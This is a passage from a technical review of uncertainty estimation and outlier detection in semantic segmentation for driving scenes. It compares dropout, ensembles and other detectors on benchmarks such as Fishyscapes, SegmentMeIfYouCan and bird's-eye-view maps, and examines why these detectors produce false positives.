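Mukhoti and Gal deliberately leave out the probability that a prediction is inaccurate given that the model is uncertain. They say that an uncertain model may or may not be accurate, and give the example of a rare class that the model identifies correctly but with uncertainty. This is reasonable for judging whether confidence can be trusted, but it means that a method can score high on their first two measures, accurate given certain and uncertain given inaccurate, and still raise many false alarms. A method that flagged every window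 as uncertain would reach 100% on the second measure.

PAvPU penalises false alarms, but it also depends on the network's accuracy. In the example, 900 of the 1,000 windows are accurate, so a score that flagged nothing would have a PAvPU of 90%, higher than the working detector's 87%. *Segmentation Re-thinking Uncertainty Estimation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) criticises this dependence and proposes a corrected measure, PAvPU Surplus. Among the segmentation networks it compares, DeepLabv3+ had high accuracy and a high PAvPU but a low PAvPU Surplus, while APCNet showed the opposite pattern. The paper adds that an overall PAvPU gives little weight to rare classes because they contribute few windows.

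Mukhoti and Gal used their measures to compare two kinds of dropout on Cityscapes, one with a fixed rate of 50% and one with a rate learned by the network. Blum and colleagues object that this test used ideal conditions and had no ordinary softmax network for comparison. In 2021, Mukhoti and colleagues included softmax entropy, along with dropout and an ensemble, but they used Pascal VOC, a collection of general photographs. Their own single-pass method did better than all three on each measure at most thresholds.

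### Sparsification error and the test on Cityscapes

Sparsification error needs no threshold. The procedure removes pixels step by step, most uncertain first, and calculates the average error of the remaining pixels after each step. It then repeats the removal in the ideal order, largest true error first. The area between the two error curves is the sparsification error (AUSE), which is zero if removing pixels by uncertainty reduces the average error as much as the ideal order does at every step.

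Gustafsson and colleagues rank pixels by predictive entropy and measure the true error with the Brier score. A pixel's Brier score is the sum over classes of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct value, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others.

| Pixel | Probability of the true class | Predictive entropy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | 0.97 | 0.135 | 0.002 |
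| Hesitant and correct | 0.51 | 0.693 | 0.480 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.03 | 0.135 | 1.882 |

The average Brier score is 0.79. Removing the pixel with the highest entropy raises it to 0.94, because the confident mistake remains. The ideal order removes the mistake first and lowers the average to 0.24. The difference of 0.70 at this step adds to the sparsification error.

One limitation is that a score can achieve a low sparsification error partly by being high on correctly labelled border pixels, which would be false positives in both tests in the four-way table. In the example, the hesitant pixel has the correct label, but its Brier score is well above that of the confident correct pixel, so the ideal order removes it earlier.

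In a 2019 experiment, Gustafsson and colleagues trained DeepLabv3 networks on 2,975 computer-generated street images and tested them on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes. Both datasets had the same classes, so the experiment tests how well uncertainty ranks errors when known classes look unfamiliar. They trained 26 networks for the ensembles and 8 for dropout. The dropout networks used a rate of 50% after each of the last four blocks of the feature extractor. They varied the number of ensemble members or dropout passes from 1 to 16.

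Sparsification error fell for both methods as the number of outputs grew, generally faster for ensembles, and segmentation accuracy improved too. Gustafsson and colleagues conclude that ensembles consistently give more useful uncertainty estimates. Their curves show the variation across repeated runs, which supports this conclusion better than a comparison of two single models would. However, the ensembles were not independent. Any two sets of 16 drawn from 26 networks share at least 6 members, so the curves probably understate the variation between large ensembles.

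They also checked calibration, which compares the network's confidence with the share of labels that are correct, because an uncertainty score can rank errors perfectly and still be far too low everywhere. As members were added, ensembles went from clearly overconfident to slightly underconfident, while dropout stayed somewhat overconfident.

These results favour both estimators. By contrast, the mutual information of the ensemble in SegmentMeIfYouCan was close to chance at finding outliers, but the networks, the formula and the test were all different.

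### The misclassification test in Fishyscapes

Blum and colleagues added an error test to the appendix of their 2019 paper. It combines two sets of foggy street images with all images from WildDash (a street dataset covering many parts of the world) and 50 random images from Mapillary Vistas (also a varied street dataset). Pixels outside the Cityscapes classes are void and do not count. All results are percentages.

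| Score | AP for wrong labels | Maximum J | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.9 | 0 | 45.5 |
| Softmax entropy | 68.4 | 43.5 | 45.5 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 70.4 | 40.7 | 30.3 |
| Dropout, predictive entropy | 73.8 | 41.6 | 30.3 |

Dropout has the higher AP for detecting errors, but the AP values are not directly comparable because the chance level is the share of wrong labels. That share is 38.9% for the ordinary network and probably higher for the dropout network, which segments these images much worse. Maximum J appears to be Youden's index, the largest difference between recall and the false positive rate at any threshold. It does not depend directly on how common errors are, and softmax entropy scores slightly higher on it. Blum and colleagues find no method that does significantly better than the others.

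The choice of formula matters less than it did for outliers in image classification, but predictive entropy still beats mutual information on the same dropout network. This makes sense because wrong labels also come from ambiguity that all outputs share. Blum and colleagues list image noise, unfamiliar content, model uncertainty and changes in how common each class is as causes of misclassification, so a score that isolates one of these will miss errors from the others.

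AP also gives a first estimate of what share of flagged pixels are mislabelled. Every pixel in this test belongs to a known class, and averaged across recall levels, the network had mislabelled about 74% of the pixels flagged by dropout's predictive entropy. The defence that a false outlier flag is a correct warning therefore largely holds on these images, but the networks also mislabelled a very large share of all pixels.

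### Errors and outliers in bird's-eye-view maps

*Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent benchmark that tests the same estimators on both tasks. Its networks combine images from several cameras around a car into a map of the scene from above. Each ensemble had three networks, and dropout used ten passes. The results below are for finding vehicles in nuScenes, a dataset of real drives, with motorcycles as the outliers. LSS and CVT are network designs, both trained here with the usual cross-entropy objective.

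| Method and design | Errors, AUROC | Errors, AP | Errors, FPR95 | Outliers, AUROC | Outliers, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, LSS | 0.909 | 31.5% | 23.4% | 0.584 | 79.9% |
| Dropout, LSS | 0.905 | 31.5% | 23.5% | 0.411 | 97.5% |
| Ensemble, LSS | 0.933 | 31.7% | 21.8% | 0.385 | 97.9% |
| Single network, CVT | 0.949 | 32.5% | 21.3% | 0.728 | 82.4% |
| Dropout, CVT | 0.946 | 33.2% | 21.3% | 0.384 | 95.7% |
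| Ensemble, CVT | 0.951 | 31.5% | 21.6% | 0.478 | 96.0% |

In the error columns, FPR95 is the share of correctly labelled pixels flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the wrong labels. By AUROC, all the methods ranked errors well, but dropout and ensembles did worse than guessing on outliers. Yu and colleagues report 16 outlier AUROCs for these two methods across nuScenes and the CARLA driving simulator, where the outliers were deer. Thirteen were below 0.5, and the best was 0.537.

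This pattern seems to fit the defence, but the table cannot show that the pixels wrongly flagged as outliers were the mislabelled ones, because Yu and colleagues used different formulas for the two tests. They scored dropout and ensembles by the variance of the outputs when testing for outliers, and by a measure of aleatoric uncertainty based on the class probabilities when testing for errors. The single networks allow the most direct comparison, because both of their scores come from the same softmax output. Their AUROC was 0.909 and 0.949 for errors, but 0.584 and 0.728 for outliers.

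The task may also exaggerate the contrast. "Not a vehicle" is an acceptable label for a deer in a network that only separates vehicles from everything else, so there is little reason to expect its outputs to disagree. A network with the Cityscapes classes has no acceptable label for a deer.

The AP for errors is much less impressive than the AUROC. On average across recall levels, only about a third of the flagged pixels had a wrong label. Yu and colleagues therefore see considerable room for improvement in error detection. At high recall, the share of errors among flagged pixels could be far lower. For example, if 2% of all pixels had wrong labels, a false positive rate of 21.3% at 95% recall would make that share only about 8%.

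Yu and colleagues also observed that networks tend to misclassify known pixels close to an unknown object and to be uncertain about them. A ring of flagged road around a deer would then count as false positives in the outlier test, even though the flags correctly warn that the network's labels there are wrong. Such warnings can still make it harder to tell where an obstacle is. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues projected uncertainty from camera images onto the map, using a network that predicts a Dirichlet distribution, and AP for animals fell from 47% in the camera view to 7% on the map. They think one reason is that the flagged regions were larger than the animals and became larger still when projected.

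### Dropout as an alarm for the whole scene

For some uses, high uncertainty on ordinary road is a useful signal. *Defensive Perception* (Vogt, Buehler and Schutera, 2023) proposes using it to detect when a car has entered conditions its network was not trained for. The system could then warn the driver or slow down. It does not need to identify which object is unfamiliar, so a flag on a dark road is not a mistake.

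Vogt and colleagues trained networks on daytime or clear-weather images from BDD10K, a varied driving dataset. They added dropout after every convolutional layer only once training was complete, which departs from the procedure of Gal and Ghahramani. Each image passed through the network five times with a dropout rate of 20%. For each pixel, every pass casts a vote for its most likely class. If n is the number of passes and v(i) is the number of votes for class i, the score is

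1 − exp(v(max) / n) / Σᵢ exp(v(i) / n)

where v(max) is the highest number of votes and the sum covers only classes with at least one vote. Five votes for one class give a score of 0, a four-to-one split gives 0.35, and a three-to-two split gives 0.45.

An image's uncertainty is the average of the uncertainties of all its pixels. Vogt and colleagues compared it with the true segmentation error using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the images have the same order when ranked by uncertainty as when ranked by error.

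| Training images | Test images | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Day | 0.68 |
| Day | Night | 0.77 |
| Day | Dawn | 0.68 |
| Clear weather | Clear weather | 0.74 |
| Clear weather | Rain | 0.71 |
| Clear weather | Snow | 0.66 |

The correlation was about as strong in unfamiliar conditions as in familiar ones, which is good evidence that dropout carries information about error under domain shift. But it is far from a guarantee for a single image, and it does not show where the errors are. An image with many small objects could have both more border uncertainty and more wrong labels, even if these were on different pixels. In both heat maps that Vogt and colleagues show, uncertainty was high along object edges. In the night scene, it was also high in much of the sky and the poorly lit road.

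A rank correlation ignores the scale of the scores, so it would be the same if every score were twice as high. The coefficients below one therefore don't support Vogt and colleagues' conclusion that their score tends to underestimate the error.

### What share of the false positives is mislabelled?

A false outlier flag is a correct warning to the extent that flagged pixels of known classes have been mislabelled by the segmentation network. *Trusting Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Some and Namboodiri, 2024) measures this share as the precision of uncertainty flags against wrong labels. The paper tests entropy, dropout and several other scores on networks trained by others, using street images from Cityscapes and night scenes from Dark Zurich. Because the scale of the scores varied between networks and images, it sets a separate threshold for each image, in one version by capping the share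 of pixels that could be flagged.

Their main conclusion is that entropy detects wrong labels with high recall, meaning that many errors are uncertain. The defence requires that many uncertain pixels are errors, which recall does not measure. Their example images include correctly labelled pixels with high entropy. They also found that the network OneFormer was so underconfident that most of its pixels had high entropy, although the highest values still matched the errors well.

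The averages from the other two studies differ widely, at about 74% for dropout in the Fishyscapes error test and about a third in the bird's-eye-view maps. Neither figure carries over to an outlier benchmark, because precision depends on how common errors are and the threshold there is different.

However, the network's error rate limits how many false positives can be correct warnings. If the network mislabels a share e of all known pixels and the detector flags a share F of them, at most e / F of the flagged known pixels can have wrong labels. At 95% recall, dropout flagged 38.5% of the known pixels in Fishyscapes Lost & Found. If the network mislabelled 10% of these pixels, at most 26% of the false positives could be correct warnings. For more than half of them to be correct warnings, the network would have to mislabel more than 19% of the known pixels. Such an error rate is possible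 in heavy fog or snow, but on ordinary streets it would be a much more serious problem than the detector's false positives.

The Lost & Found labels don't show how many of these false positives were segmentation errors, because Blum and colleagues marked each pixel only as object, background or void, without distinguishing road, building or vegetation within the background. The check would be possible on Fishyscapes Static, whose backgrounds come from Cityscapes images with full class labels. One could take the pixels flagged at 95% recall and count how many of those from known classes the same network had mislabelled.

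## Experiments that change one factor

Benchmarks compare whole systems, which often differ in network, training data and score at once. An experiment that changes only one of these can test whether it causes false positives, because removing a real cause should reduce their number. Only a few such experiments used dropout or an ensemble. Researchers tested most of the corrections below on other detectors, so the results are often only indirect evidence about those two methods.

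### Adding dropout to a network

In *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift*, Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2019) compared networks of the same design with and without dropout. All learned the Cityscapes classes from Mapillary Vistas street images. The plain network used its maximum softmax probability as the outlier score. The dropout networks had dropout layers throughout, processed each image 50 times and used epistemic uncertainty as the score.

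Both tests used street scenes from WildDash. In one, half of the pixels came from WildDash and half from LSUN, a collection of photographs of other scenes, so random scores would give an average precision (AP) of 50%. In the other, Bevandić and colleagues pasted animals into the WildDash scenes, with each animal covering at least 1% of the image.

| Network | AP, whole outlier images | AP, pasted animals | mIoU |
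|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 55.65 | 6.01 | 49.07 |
| Dropout rate 20% | 64.09 | 11.87 | 49.13 |
| Dropout rate 50% | 63.37 | 13.18 | 47.25 |

Dropout about doubled the average precision (AP) on pasted animals, from 6.01% to 13.18%. As a rough average over recall levels, this reduced the number of pixels wrongly flagged as outliers from 16 for every correctly flagged one to between six and seven. Networks that were also trained on examples of outliers reached an AP between 33.59% and 57.31%.

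The comparison changes slightly more than one factor, because the score changes along with the network. Scoring the dropout networks by maximum softmax probability would separate the gain due to training with dropout from the gain due to measuring disagreement. The two dropout rates make a cleaner comparison. Raising the rate from 20% to 50% added 1.3 points on the animals and took away 0.7 on the whole images, which is less than the variation between random selections of LSUN images. The rate therefore seems to matter much less than whether the network uses dropout.

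Bevandić and colleagues write that dropout lowered segmentation accuracy, but their figures show this only for the higher rate. At a rate of 20%, mIoU was as good as without dropout. This makes it more likely that the smaller design of the dropout network in Fishyscapes caused much of its mIoU gap, which was 6.5 points below the ordinary network.

The plain network's score maps were high along class borders and around the edges of the pasted animals, but not across the animals' interiors. Bevandić and colleagues describe the dropout maps as similar but do not print them. This comparison was made only by eye, but it agrees with the maps of Kendall and colleagues and counts against the claim that dropout largely solves the border problem.

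A second comparison uses a stronger network, DeepLabv3+. In *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2021) computed several scores with the same network design and tested them on the road area of 1,203 Lost & Found images and on 30 Fishyscapes images with pasted objects.

| Score | Lost & Found, AP | Lost & Found, FPR95 | Pasted objects, AP | Pasted objects, FPR95 |
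|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 27% | 32% | 17% | 21% |
| Softmax entropy | 46% | 35% | 28% | 18% |
| Dropout | 55% | 21% | 26% | 23% |

Dropout flagged far fewer ordinary pixels on the road than either softmax score did. It was no better than entropy on the images with pasted objects, where buildings and vegetation are also scored, although 30 images is a small sample.

These figures also help show how much dropout's results depend on the network, which SegmentMeIfYouCan left open because it ran dropout only on an older one. On a similar selection of Lost & Found images, SegmentMeIfYouCan reported an FPR95 of 36.0% for dropout and 33.2% for maximum softmax. The softmax figure is almost the same in both studies, so the selections are probably about equally hard. If so, dropout's improvement from 36.0% to 21% would come mainly from the better network, unless the two studies computed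 the dropout score differently.

### Training on more varied streets

For their own detector, Bevandić and colleagues added a second output, or "head", to the segmentation network. The first head labels the known classes. The second learns to separate pixels of street scenes from pixels of ImageNet photographs, which the researchers shrank and pasted into the training images. Where the second head detects an outlier, it overrides the class label.

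They then trained this detector on different street images and left the rest of the method unchanged.

| Training streets | AP, whole outlier images | AP, pasted animals | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 66.57 | 13.85 | 11.12 |
| Vistas | 99.25 | 46.83 | 47.17 |
| Both | 99.29 | 53.68 | 47.78 |

In the printed examples, the detector trained on Cityscapes flagged almost every pixel of the WildDash streets as an outlier. Training on Vistas removed most of these false positives. Vistas covers more cameras, times of day and kinds of weather, but it is also a much larger dataset, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the test images and the outliers used in training stayed the same, so the result is strong evidence that unfamiliar examples of known classes cause false positives.

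The network trained on Cityscapes also segmented WildDash poorly, with an mIoU of 11%. Many of the pixels it falsely flagged as outliers must therefore have been misclassified, and a test of error detection would have counted those flags as correct.

The result is only indirect evidence about dropout. The second head learned to tell Cityscapes from ImageNet, and it may have done so partly by recognising the look of images from the Cityscapes camera. Any picture from another camera would then resemble an outlier. A dropout network has no such training, so its scores might rise less on WildDash. Two dropout networks, one trained on each set of streets, could test this if their false positives were compared on the same WildDash images.

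More varied training data did not remove every false positive of this kind. Bevandić and colleagues submitted two models to the WildDash benchmark, both trained on Vistas, Cityscapes and the public WildDash images. One detected outliers with a second head, and the other used its class probabilities. In images with lens distortion, mIoU dropped by 22% for the two-head model and 7% for the other. In overexposed images, it dropped by 35% and 24%, respectively. The two-head model tended to flag every pixel in such images as an outlier, and a flagged pixel of a known class counts as an error.

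Wider training data can also make a model miss real outliers. Models trained only on Vistas flagged a windscreen wiper, which has no class of its own. Models also trained on WildDash did not, although training ignored the wiper pixels. Bevandić and colleagues think that the mere presence of wipers in the training images affected the network's features. A model may therefore fail to flag an unlabelled object that often appears in its training images.

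The outlier examples used in training also affect false positives. ImageNet photographs often have road, sky or vegetation in the background, and a detector trained on the full pictures learns to treat these as outliers. When Bevandić and colleagues used only the part of each picture inside the box around its main object, mIoU rose from 43.68% to 47.17% and AP on the animals from 45.96% to 46.83%. This problem affects only detectors trained on outliers, which normally excludes dropout and ensembles.

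They also swapped the part of the network that extracts image features. Across six versions of the network, AP on the animals ranged from 36.88% to 56.18%, and the versions that segmented better tended to detect outliers worse. This range is more than twice the gain from dropout in the earlier comparison. When two detectors run on different networks, a difference of 10 or even 15 points in AP may therefore have little to do with the outlier scores they use.

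### Weather and damaged images

Franchi and colleagues tested dropout and an ensemble under different weather conditions on the computer-generated streets of MUAD. The false positive rate of both methods rose by more than 20 percentage points between normal and very bad weather. AUROC and calibration error (the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy) help explain the rise.

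| Method | AUROC, normal | AUROC, mildly bad | AUROC, very bad | Calibration error, normal | Calibration error, mildly bad | Calibration error, very bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.862 | 0.635 | 0.602 | 0.061 | 0.308 | 0.436 |
| Dropout | 0.844 | 0.751 | 0.686 | 0.065 | 0.133 | 0.381 |
| Ensemble | 0.871 | 0.654 | 0.610 | 0.059 | 0.245 | 0.423 |

In mildly bad weather, the ensemble lost almost as much AUROC as the single network, while dropout lost less than half as much. Dropout's confidence also stayed closer to its accuracy. Calibration error doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, but segmentation became so poor in bad weather that the networks were almost certainly overconfident.

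That overconfidence complicates the domain-shift explanation. If the networks were too sure of their labels on rainy streets, the scores of many ordinary pixels cannot have risen as much as they should have. The false positive rate at 95% recall may have risen partly because rain or fog made the unknown objects harder to see, which lowered their scores.

The effect also occurs in methods other than dropout and ensembles. Franchi and colleagues' own detector needs only one pass and compares each pixel's features with a set of learned reference points. Its false positive rate was the lowest of the methods in every condition, but it also rose, from 35.5% to 53.8% and then to 64.1%.

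A stricter experiment keeps the same photographs and changes only their quality. Franchi and colleagues added noise, blur, artificial snow, fog and other disturbances to Cityscapes images at five strengths. At the highest strength, mIoU fell from 71.9% to 25.6% for dropout and from 77.2% to 28.7% for the ensemble. Calibration error rose from 0.116 to 0.218 for dropout and from 0.114 to 0.173 for the ensemble.

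They did not count outlier flags on these images, though the set-up would suit a test of false positives well. The disturbances add no unknown objects, so every extra flag on a labelled pixel would be a false positive caused by the disturbance. With a threshold fixed on the clean images, the count would measure almost directly how domain shift affects dropout and ensembles.

### Correcting class borders

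Two of the detectors in the 2019 experiments share the same network design and training data, so comparing them helps test the effect of class borders on false positives. One has a single head trained to spread class probabilities evenly on outliers. The other is the two-head detector, whose outlier score does not depend on whether the network is uncertain between two known classes. AP on the animals was 41.72% with one head and 46.83% with two. On closer inspection, Bevandić and colleagues found that the single head produced many false positives at class borders.

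Results from a third version suggest that borders were not the main problem on these images. This version makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, so the probabilities need not add up to one. Its score maps were also high at borders, but its AP on the animals was 57.31%, the best of the four detectors that trained on outliers. According to Bevandić and colleagues, it seemed to handle unfamiliar streets better. However, its mIoU was lower, at 42.72% against 47.37% for the two-head detector.

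The correction by Jung and colleagues uses averaging to remove high scores in a band along each predicted border. Suppose the road and the pavement score 0.1 and the uncertain strip between them scores 0.7. The correction replaces the strip's scores with averages from the clear road and pavement, which lowers them to about 0.1 and removes the false positives.

A narrow plank on the road could disappear in the same way. If the network labels it as "pole", it has a predicted border on each side, and all of its pixels may take on the road's low score. Wide objects lose their original scores only at the edges.

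*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collects results for this method from earlier papers. These results are for the complete method, which also rescales the scores for each class, so they do not isolate the effect of the border step.

| Test images | Maximum softmax, AP | Maximum softmax, FPR95 | Standardized Max Logits, AP | Standardized Max Logits, FPR95 |
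|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 28.0% | 72.0% | 46.8% | 39.5% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 1.3% | 44.8% | 31.7% | 21.9% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 12.9% | 39.8% | 52.1% | 20.5% |
| Road Anomaly | 15.7% | 71.4% | 17.5% | 70.7% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 15.7% | 16.6% | 3.4% | 36.8% |

The method roughly halved FPR95 on three datasets but more than doubled it on RoadObstacle21. Scoring on that dataset covers only the road surface, so there are few borders between known classes to correct, and many of the obstacles are small enough for the band to cover. This would explain the increase, but a weaker network or the rescaling might also explain it.

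The figures for Road Anomaly also depend on who reports them. *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lists an FPR95 of 68.2% for maximum softmax and 49.7% for Standardized Max Logits, which means Standardized Max Logits removes more than a quarter of the false positives. The reduction is about 1% in the figures from He and colleagues.

### Raising the scores of outliers

Training on outliers can also test whether confident mistakes on unknown objects cause false positives at high recall. Chan and colleagues trained a finished DeepLabv3+ network for four more epochs (passes through the training images). For every ten Cityscapes images, they added one from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, excluding those that contained Cityscapes classes such as people and cars. They trained the network to predict the correct labels on the Cityscapes images and to give all 19 classes the same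 probability on the COCO images, which maximises entropy.

The score was softmax entropy divided by its maximum, log 19, so it ranged from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of ordinary road pixels that the detector flagged in the Lost & Found images.

| Threshold | Before outlier training | After outlier training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.60% | 5.22% |
| 0.3 | 0.38% | 0.30% |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.04% |
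| Low enough for 95% recall | 35% | 9% |

The training removed about three quarters of the false positives at 95% recall, but it barely changed how much of the road was flagged at a fixed threshold. Most of the gain must therefore come from higher uncertainty scores on the obstacles, which let the detector reach 95% recall with a higher threshold. The original network was too confident about some obstacles, and the low threshold needed to detect them caused a large part of its false positives at high recall.

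The same training lowered FPR95 from 18% to 5% on the Fishyscapes images with pasted objects. It also lowered segmentation accuracy by one point of mIoU. With a weaker network, DualGCNNet, FPR95 on Lost & Found fell from 30% to 12%, but mIoU dropped by four points.

This experiment used the entropy of a single network. Ensembles and dropout networks can also make confident mistakes on obstacles, so the same remedy should help their predictive entropy. It would probably help mutual information less, because if every output is trained to spread its probabilities evenly on unknown objects, the outputs agree there and the mutual information is close to zero.

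### Filtering out false regions

Chan and colleagues then added a second classifier to discard falsely detected regions. They join neighbouring pixels above the entropy threshold into regions and describe each region by a list of numbers, including the mean and variance of the entropy and of two other uncertainty measures, the average probability of each class, the region's size, and the ratio of its interior to its edge. A logistic regression turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability, which determines whether the region is kept.

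The region's average entropy influenced the decision most. Its shape could help recognise a border, because a thin line has a lot of edge and little interior.

Chan and colleagues tested the filter with and without the outlier training, so the two effects can be separated. The counts on Lost & Found at a threshold of 0.3 were as follows.

| Network | False regions, no filter | Missed objects, no filter | False regions, with filter | Missed objects, with filter |
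|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7,349 | 218 | 412 | 302 |
| After outlier training | 8,068 | 191 | 290 | 308 |

The filter removed 94% of the false-positive regions from the original network and 96% from the network after outlier training. In the second case, it reduced the number per image from 6.7 to about 0.24. The filter also discarded correct detections, which raised the number of missed objects by 117. The published F1 scores suggest that the images contain roughly 1,650 objects, so the share missed rose from about 12% to 19%.

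Raising the threshold also removes false regions, but it misses many more objects than using the filter does. After outlier training, a threshold of 0.6 without the filter left 327 false regions and missed 613 objects. A threshold of 0.3 with the filter left fewer false regions and missed half as many objects.

Arnez and colleagues propose that uncertainty scores produce false positives because they lack information about structure. In the top row of the table, the network and its outputs stay the same, and only the use of neighbouring pixels changes. Most of the false regions disappear, which supports the proposal, at least as an explanation of why high scores go uncorrected. But the filter also learned from labelled examples of true and false regions, and a detector without such examples could not use the same information as well.

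The counts are also favourable because they cover only the road and treat a region as true if even one of its pixels overlaps an obstacle. For each region it classified, the filter had also trained on all the others in the same test set, some possibly from the same image. With a new camera or in another country, it would probably remove fewer false regions or discard more real ones.

The method does not require softmax entropy. One could compute the same list of numbers from dropout or ensemble outputs and add the disagreement among those outputs to the list, but Chan and colleagues did not test this.

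### Combining uncertainty with a redrawn image

Di Biase and colleagues combine uncertainty with other information by adding three maps to the redrawing method of Lis and colleagues, in which a network compares the photograph with a redrawn street. The first map is the softmax entropy of the segmentation network. The second, the softmax distance, is highest when the two most probable classes are equally probable. The third compares the features that an ImageNet network extracts from the photograph and from the redrawn image, so that a car redrawn in the wrong colour matters less than a crate redrawn as a car. None of the maps comes from dropout or an ensemble.

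The comparison network receives these maps as input, and its output is then averaged with them using fixed weights found by trying many combinations. Di Biase and colleagues trained the comparison network on known objects with swapped labels, as in the earlier method, and also on the void regions of Cityscapes, because the segmentation network tends to be uncertain there.

They trained each version five times from different random weights. The table starts with their improved copy of the method by Lis and colleagues and adds the changes one at a time. The values are averages and standard deviations, in percent.

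| Version | Lost & Found, AP | Lost & Found, FPR95 | Static, AP | Static, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier redrawing method | 6 ± 1 | 48 ± 12 | 8 ± 1 | 63 ± 18 |
| New comparison network | 15 ± 5 | 63 ± 12 | 14 ± 4 | 57 ± 11 |
| With void regions in training | 39 ± 9 | 64 ± 10 | 38 ± 8 | 51 ± 4 |
| With the three maps as input | 58 ± 9 | 66 ± 8 | 57 ± 6 | 41 ± 12 |
| With the maps in the final average | 55 ± 5 | 40 ± 5 | 62 ± 5 | 26 ± 1 |

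On Lost & Found, the first three changes raised AP from 6% to 58% without lowering FPR95. The highest scores fell on real obstacles much more often, but finding nearly all of the obstacles still required a very low threshold. Averaging in the three maps then lowered FPR95 by 26 points and AP by only three.

Di Biase and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence in the comparison network. If the network gives an obstacle a score near zero, a moderate entropy value can raise the average, so the threshold does not have to drop as far. Uncertainty then reduces false positives at high recall, although entropy alone produces many. The ablation adds and removes the three maps together, so the comparison of image features may contribute more than the two softmax maps.

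Letting the network learn the weights of the final average raised AP on Lost & Found from 55.1% to 59.6%, but it also raised FPR95 from 39.6% to 58.6%. The learned average apparently gave too much weight to the overconfident comparison. Using faster but less accurate networks for labelling and redrawing also raised FPR95, from 39.6% to 46.4% on Lost & Found and from 25.6% to 36.1% on Static.

On the hidden Lost & Found test images, the complete method had an FPR95 of 15.8%, compared with 38.5% for dropout. Most of its remaining errors are in scenes that look unlike a city street, on obstacles that blend into the background, and on objects of only a few pixels. The method took about 1.5 seconds per image, most of it for the segmentation network.

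### Separate thresholds for suspicious regions

Liu and colleagues address a different cause, the use of one threshold for the whole image. In OoDDINO, an object detector first draws boxes around things that may be outliers. A small network then chooses one threshold for the pixels inside the boxes and another for those outside.

In the earlier example of wet and dry roads, no single threshold worked because obstacles on the dry road scored 0.3 and the wet road itself scored 0.5. With a box around each obstacle, the detector could use a threshold of 0.2 inside the boxes and 0.6 outside them. It would find the obstacles on both roads, and the only false positives would be wet road inside a box.

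They added this to two existing detectors without retraining them. RPL trains an extra module to produce outlier scores, and RbA gives a high score to pixels that don't fit any known class. Both are single networks that work without dropout. The figures are percentages.

| Detector | RoadAnomaly21, AP | RoadAnomaly21, FPR95 | RoadObstacle21, AP | RoadObstacle21, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPL | 83.4 | 11.7 | 85.9 | 0.6 |
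| RPL with OoDDINO | 87.3 | 7.8 | 94.1 | 0.06 |
| RbA | 90.9 | 11.6 | 91.8 | 0.5 |
| RbA with OoDDINO | 85.6 | 7.7 | 94.5 | 0.05 |

Detection has improved greatly since the first benchmarks. At 95% recall on RoadAnomaly21, dropout produced more than four false-positive pixels for every true positive (an FPR95 of 69.5%). RPL with OoDDINO produces about one for every two true positives.

The ablation for RPL uses different starting values, so it presumably covers other images. It gives FPR95 for each step.

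| Version | Road Anomaly | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPL alone | 17.74% | 7.18% | 0.09% |
| Plain boxes, everything outside them counted as ordinary | 28.50% | 21.25% | 15.30% |
| Plain boxes with two thresholds | 12.58% | 6.50% | 0.08% |
| Boxes that use uncertainty | 9.58% | 6.73% | 0.07% |
| Complete method | 4.78% | 3.82% | 0.05% |

Ignoring everything outside the boxes, an obvious way to try to remove false positives, increased FPR95 on all three datasets. When the object detector misses an obstacle, the obstacle's pixels get the lowest possible score. The threshold inside the remaining boxes then has to fall to make up for the lost recall, so more ordinary pixels there exceed it. Using separate thresholds inside and outside the boxes avoids this because an obstacle outside them can still be detected if its score is high enough.

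The result in the fourth row also supports using uncertainty. Liu and colleagues gave the object detector each pixel's softmax entropy and softmax distance, along with the predicted labels. This improved the boxes enough to reduce FPR95 on RoadObstacle21 from 15.30% to 0.07%, even without the two thresholds.

The correction can lose parts of larger objects. On RoadAnomaly21, the average overlap between real objects and flagged regions fell from 49.7% to 48.1% for RPL and from 55.7% to 46.2% for RbA, and RbA's AP also fell by about five points. On RoadObstacle21, the overlap increased for both. Large animals and vehicles seem to be affected more than small obstacles, perhaps because a box covers only part of them.

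### Adding knowledge from language

He and colleagues attribute false positives on sky and vegetation to unusual clouds, colours or textures. A cloud can look unlike those in the training images but still be recognisable as sky. Their method, VL-Anomaly, therefore uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text.

The underlying detector, Mask2Anomaly, labels whole segments instead of separate pixels. He et al. add a module that learns to bring each pixel's features close to CLIP's representation of its class name. For every known class, they compute a weighted sum of the detector's confidence (weight 0.7), the similarity between the pixel and the class name (0.2), and the similarity between the whole image and the class name (0.1). The outlier score is one minus the highest of these sums, so a strange cloud gets a lower score if its features still match "sky".

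| Test images | Mask2Anomaly, AP | Mask2Anomaly, FPR95 | VL-Anomaly, AP | VL-Anomaly, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 88.7% | 14.6% | 95.1% | 3.5% |
| Road Anomaly | 79.7% | 13.2% | 79.2% | 12.9% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 93.3% | 0.2% | 91.0% | 0.6% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 90.4% | 1.9% | 90.7% | 2.3% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 46.0% | 4.4% | 69.5% | 8.4% |

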